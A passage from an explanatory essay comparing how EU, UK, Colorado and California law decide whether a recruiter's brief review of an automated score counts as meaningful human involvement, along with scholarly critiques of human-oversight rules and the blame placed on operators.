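The rule goes back to a 1995 directive. When the European Commission explained its draft in 1992, it worried that officials would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result and so abdicate their own responsibility. That concern describes automation bias well, but the resulting rule covers only decisions with no real human involvement. It may not cover a decision by an official who reads the file and then defers to the computer anyway.

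In their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making, the EU's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would also have put the retailer outside Article 22 because a recruiter clicked. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision has to review it and consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023, in a case about drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. The court considered the involvement of Uber employees little more than symbolic.

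The recruiter's glance would therefore probably not count as human involvement. The retailer may still have acted lawfully, because under the guidelines an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automated sifting to reach a contract with anyone. In November 2025 the Commission proposed text that kept the word "solely" but widened this exception, so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

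### When the score is the decision

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every consumer loan application from someone with a low score.

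The judges wanted the applicant to be able to get an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give one, and the bank could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

The ruling makes it harder for an organisation to count a later click as human involvement. If the retailer's recruiters reject nearly everyone with a red label, a court could find that the label was the decision. But the ruling concerned a score from a separate company, whereas a recruitment supplier usually processes applications on the employer's behalf. The Court also did not define how heavily an organisation must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision.

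The Court said more about explanations in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient. It might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company claiming trade secrets has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two interests.

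This right applies to decisions that fall under Article 22. The rejected applicant can claim it because the recruiter only glanced, but would lose it if the recruiter had read the answers properly. The EU's AI Act fills part of this gap by giving people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that rely on a high-risk system, whether or not a person was also involved.

### Oversight as a design requirement

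Article 14 of the AI Act sets a requirement for the product rather than classifying individual decisions. Anyone who supplies a high-risk AI system, a category that includes software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

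None of this requires a person to approve each result. Oversight has to match the risk, so a supervisor who monitors the system and can stop it may be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watch list. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for police and border work.

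These duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, from 2 December 2027. The retailer's supplier could comply with Article 14 by providing a clear display, a warning about automation bias and a working override button, even if the recruiter ignored all three. The retailer would be at greater legal risk under Article 26 if it gave recruiters so many applications that they had no time to open them.

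### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. The new text, in force since February 2026, comes from the section of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 headed *Automated decision-making*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. In the retailer's case, profiling means using the applicant's answers to predict how well they would suit the job.

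Failing the test for meaningful human involvement has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Solely automated decisions are generally lawful in the UK, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision before it applies to the person, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind it. The organisation should also record how the reviewer was involved. These criteria apply every time, so ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

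This affects most of the arrangements in use. Under selective review, the cases that never reach a person are solely automated. A manager who signs off 12,000 results based on a summary table has not considered the data behind any one of them, so run sign-off doesn't seem to count as human involvement either. Auditing a sample of decisions doesn't count because it happens after they are made. Helping to design the software doesn't count because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

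The ICO published this guidance for consultation in March 2026, and it was still a draft in June. The guidance is good evidence of how the ICO interprets the Act, but the courts may interpret the Act differently.

The recruiter's glance is almost identical to one described in a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on employers that use automated recruitment tools. A manager can see each candidate's score and answers and has been trained to review them all, but concentrates on the candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated.

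The ICO frequently found signs that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and that they rubber-stamped those scores or, in some cases, did not intervene at all. It gives no figures for how often this happened. Most of the employers it dealt with nevertheless believed that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager selected the candidates by hand. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

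Two candidates for the same job can therefore fall under different rules. The green candidate gets a human decision and the red candidate gets an automated one, even though the same manager clicked in both cases. Red candidates are the least likely to have someone check for a mistake, although they need that check most. The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or treat the rejections as automated and provide the safeguards.

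Parliament set a much lower standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so the three-second glance would meet that standard. The police must meet the same standard of meaningful involvement as an employer, but they can delay doing so. For example, if telling a suspect about an automated decision would obstruct an investigation, they may withhold the usual safeguards as long as a person meaningfully reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether a particular kind of case has meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to decide whether the recruiter's glance counts.

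### Colorado's presumption

Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Byte Back (2026), the new Automated Decision-Making Technology Act is narrower and centres on transparency and disclosure. From 1 January 2027, it applies to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and public benefits.

*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the Act covers technology whose output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The decision does not have to be solely automated, so the Act can cover a tool even when a person makes the decision.

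It is hard to prove what influenced a recruiter, so the state's attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that assign the burden of proof. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the rules, which presume that a software-generated rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision.

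The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided. It helps to show that this person:

- independently reviewed substantial information other than the software's output
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so
- had the authority and the subject-matter expertise for such a review
- made a decision that was not consistent with the output

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies, because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list. The retailer in the example has no evidence to rebut it either, because its recruiter looked at no other information and spent three seconds on the case.

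The presumption determines whether the Act covers the decision. It does not make the rejection unlawful or show that anyone discriminated. If the Act applies, the retailer has 30 days to send the applicant a disclosure explaining the software's role, and 15 days to answer any request for more information. If the applicant asks for a human review, the retailer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the rules also set out when a company can decline such a request.

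AI "may not assist" in that review. The new reviewer therefore has to work from the applicant's answers, which keeps a faulty score from influencing a second person. The ban may also rule out help that would make the reviewer more accurate, such as software that finds the relevant passage in a long application. 45 days is a long time in recruitment, so the applicant may win the review after the retailer has filled the job.

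### A law that nobody can yet enforce

Staney noted on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, companies get 60 days to correct a violation, and rejected applicants gain no new right to sue.

A court case has postponed enforcement further. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the 2024 law, and the US government joined the case on its side. The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), issued in April with the state's agreement, requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continued, within 28 days of the rules' final adoption. If the adoption on 19 November counts as final, the deadline is 17 December.

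The order also covers any replacement for the 2024 law passed in the same legislative session. It bars the attorney general from opening an investigation or bringing a case over violations that occur up to 14 days after the judge rules on the injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) describes such violations as protected from penalties and investigation. If so, the state could not act on them later, and a retailer that ignores the Act in January may never face a penalty for that month's rejections.

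### The same recruiter under four tests

California's new rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but their test is closer to Europe's. They cover software that a business uses to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that reviewers count as involved only if they understand what the output means and how to use it, examine it along with any other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently. The rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue.

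The table applies the four tests to different versions of the recruiter's work. Some entries are inferences from guidance, because no court has ruled on these exact facts.

| What the recruiter does | EU (GDPR) | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glances at the score and clicks "reject" | Probably solely automated | Solely automated, in the ICO's view | Covered | Covered |
| Reads the answers and CV, and weighs the score | Not solely automated | Not solely automated | Not covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this |
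| Reads the answers and CV, and never sees the score | Not solely automated | Not solely automated | Not covered | No presumption |

All four tests cover a decision that a recruiter only glances at. They differ when the recruiter reviews the application carefully but also sees a score. In Europe and California, careful review exempts the decision from the rules on automated decisions, while in Colorado the employer must still be able to prove that the review took place.

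A recruiter who records a judgement before seeing the score falls somewhere between the last two rows. Researchers have tested this procedure as a way to reduce automation bias. If the recruiter can still change the answer after seeing the score, the score was probably part of the decision under Colorado law. The first, independent judgement would then be good evidence in rebuttal.

### Disputes over Colorado's line

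The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wanted a narrower law. Its *Colorado ADMT Comments* argued for excluding tools that merely inform a person who keeps full authority and exercises independent judgement. In August, the state proposed two definitions of material influence. One required a score to be a "substantial factor", and the other included any score whose effect was more than trifling. The Chamber's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* supported the first, which the state chose.

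The Chamber still objected to the presumption. An October draft presumed that the software had influenced a decision when the decision-maker had reviewed its output about the person and the decision was consistent with that output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on the Chamber's behalf that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, so it would apply more often as the software improved. Crenshaw added that this seems to remove any incentive for human review.

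Software influences a rejection only if the recruiter would have decided differently without it. Suppose a recruiter carefully reads the applications of 100 people with red labels and rejects 90. If the recruiter would have rejected the same 90 without seeing the labels, the software influenced nothing. If the recruiter would have rejected only 70 of them, the software accounts for 20 rejections. But nobody can tell from the files which 20 they were, so the law has to decide who bears that uncertainty. It is reasonable to put the burden on the employer, who chose the software, set the workload and holds the records, while a rejected applicant has only a letter.

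The point about incentives is weaker. An employer that arranges and documents a real review can rebut the presumption, so the rules reward review instead of discouraging it. But they also give managers a reason to encourage a few overrides for the record, because a decision that contradicts the score helps the employer's case. An override is no better evidence of careful thought than agreement is, and most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm made worse decisions by doing so.

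Consumer groups had the opposite complaint. In a joint comment on the October draft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay called the draft a positive step but objected to provisions that companies could use to evade responsibility. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams told the public hearing that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

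The rebuttal could become such a provision. The employer writes its own account of how much time a recruiter had and what the recruiter read, and a recruiter can tick a box marked "I reviewed the CV" without reading it. If the state accepts such forms, the presumption will achieve little. Automatic records, such as logs of which documents the recruiter opened and for how long, would be harder to fake but would also mean closer surveillance of staff.

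The Chamber and EPIC both worry about paperwork replacing judgement. The Chamber fears that honest reviewers will have to produce such paperwork, while EPIC fears that dishonest companies will hide behind it.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) goes further than either of them and doubts that such rules work at all. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. Green objects to all of them, first citing experimental evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

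Green infers from this that the policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that wants to use a controversial algorithm can answer its critics by promising that an official will make the final decision. This promise makes the algorithm seem safe without making it more accurate. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can both blame the official.

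Green would therefore shift the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to proceed.

The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. When scores were too low, call workers in Allegheny County seem to have made good use of what they found in the records. But the proposal does not depend on every reviewer failing. If reviewers do well in one office and poorly in another, that is a reason to require evidence from each office.

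None of the legal tests above depends on a measured catch rate. Colorado's rules come closest to Green's idea because they require proof, but only of the conditions of the review. A recruiter could have plenty of time, full authority and 20 years of experience and still miss most of the software's errors. The planted test cases and rechecked overrides described earlier would provide better evidence, and a regulator could ask for them without changing the definition of human involvement.

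Green's proposal would require an agency to justify an algorithm but not the manual process it would replace, so the agency may keep the worse of the two. The officials who decided cases before the algorithm probably never had to prove their accuracy. A fairer rule would require the agency to measure the algorithm and the officials on the same cases.

### Dignity and the right to be heard

Good test results would not satisfy many defenders of human decision-makers, whose reasons have little to do with accuracy. In *Binary Governance*, Margot Kaminski (2019) separates the concern that algorithms make errors and discriminate from the concerns that they fail to treat people as individuals and that their decisions lack an acceptable justification. A perfectly accurate score could still offend someone who wanted another person to consider their circumstances.

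Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base a similar view on equality between citizens. A judge or juror could one day stand accused, and so decides knowing that others could judge them in the same way, but a machine is never in that position. The argument is most persuasive for criminal trials. Recruiters also apply for jobs, but they do not exercise state power over a fellow citizen when they reject someone for a shop job.

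Contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision, is another reason to want a person involved. An applicant who believes the software misread an answer needs somebody who can understand the objection and act on it. The Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough, because people must also be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong. Thornhill also wants a record of what human reviewers actually considered.

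These are good arguments for having a person who listens, but they don't justify the recruiter's click. An applicant whose answers nobody read has not been considered individually, and may be worse off than if the employer had openly automated the decision, because the employer can claim that a person decided. In the UK, a retailer that admits the rejection was automated must offer human intervention and a chance to contest it, but one that wrongly believes its recruiter was meaningfully involved will probably offer neither.

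The arguments also don't always require approval before a decision takes effect. A person can listen just as well on appeal if the applicant knows about the right to appeal and the delay does no lasting harm. In the earlier rent supplement example, an appeal would not be enough because the delay does lasting harm. Because few people appeal, the right may protect the dignity of only the most confident or best-informed applicants.

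In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq doubts that people should have a general claim to a human decision. Huq points out that human decision-makers are also opaque and biased, and suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. That right could serve someone who mainly wants the correct result better than a recruiter's three-second review. It would not help someone who wants to be heard, so Huq's right and the right to contest a decision are better treated as complements than as alternatives.

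### Who takes the blame

Another argument for approval gates is that they provide a named decision-maker, but this is valuable only if that person controlled the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, and so protect the system and the companies behind it, despite having had little control over what happened. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

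One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close the valve, not that it had closed. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators for misreading the display, although it was very easy to misread. The recruiter's position is less dramatic but similar, because the red label appears to describe the applicant but shows only how a model rated some answers.

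The retailer cannot easily pass its legal responsibility on to the recruiter. The GDPR places duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and Colorado's Act places them on the companies that develop or deploy the software. The policyholders sued Cigna itself over the denials its doctors had signed.

Suppliers may also be responsible. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose recruitment software many US employers use, alleging discrimination in a long series of rejections. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, since its software allegedly took part in deciding whom to reject. The judge assumed the allegations were true and did not decide whether anyone had discriminated.

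A company that is legally responsible for a decision can still blame an employee for it. If a newspaper reports that the retailer rejected an excellent applicant, the retailer may discipline the recruiter, who had been told to review every application and had clicked "reject" after three seconds. The retailer's training materials would support its account. The manager in the ICO's case study had likewise been trained to review all the scores.

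The recruiter's workload is the best evidence on who was at fault. Suppose the retailer expected 400 decisions in a seven-hour day, but a recruiter who spent five minutes on each applicant's answers could finish only 84. A log that records how many applications the manager assigned that day would show that no recruiter could have followed the instructions. If the log recorded only names, clicks and times, the failure would look like one employee's carelessness.
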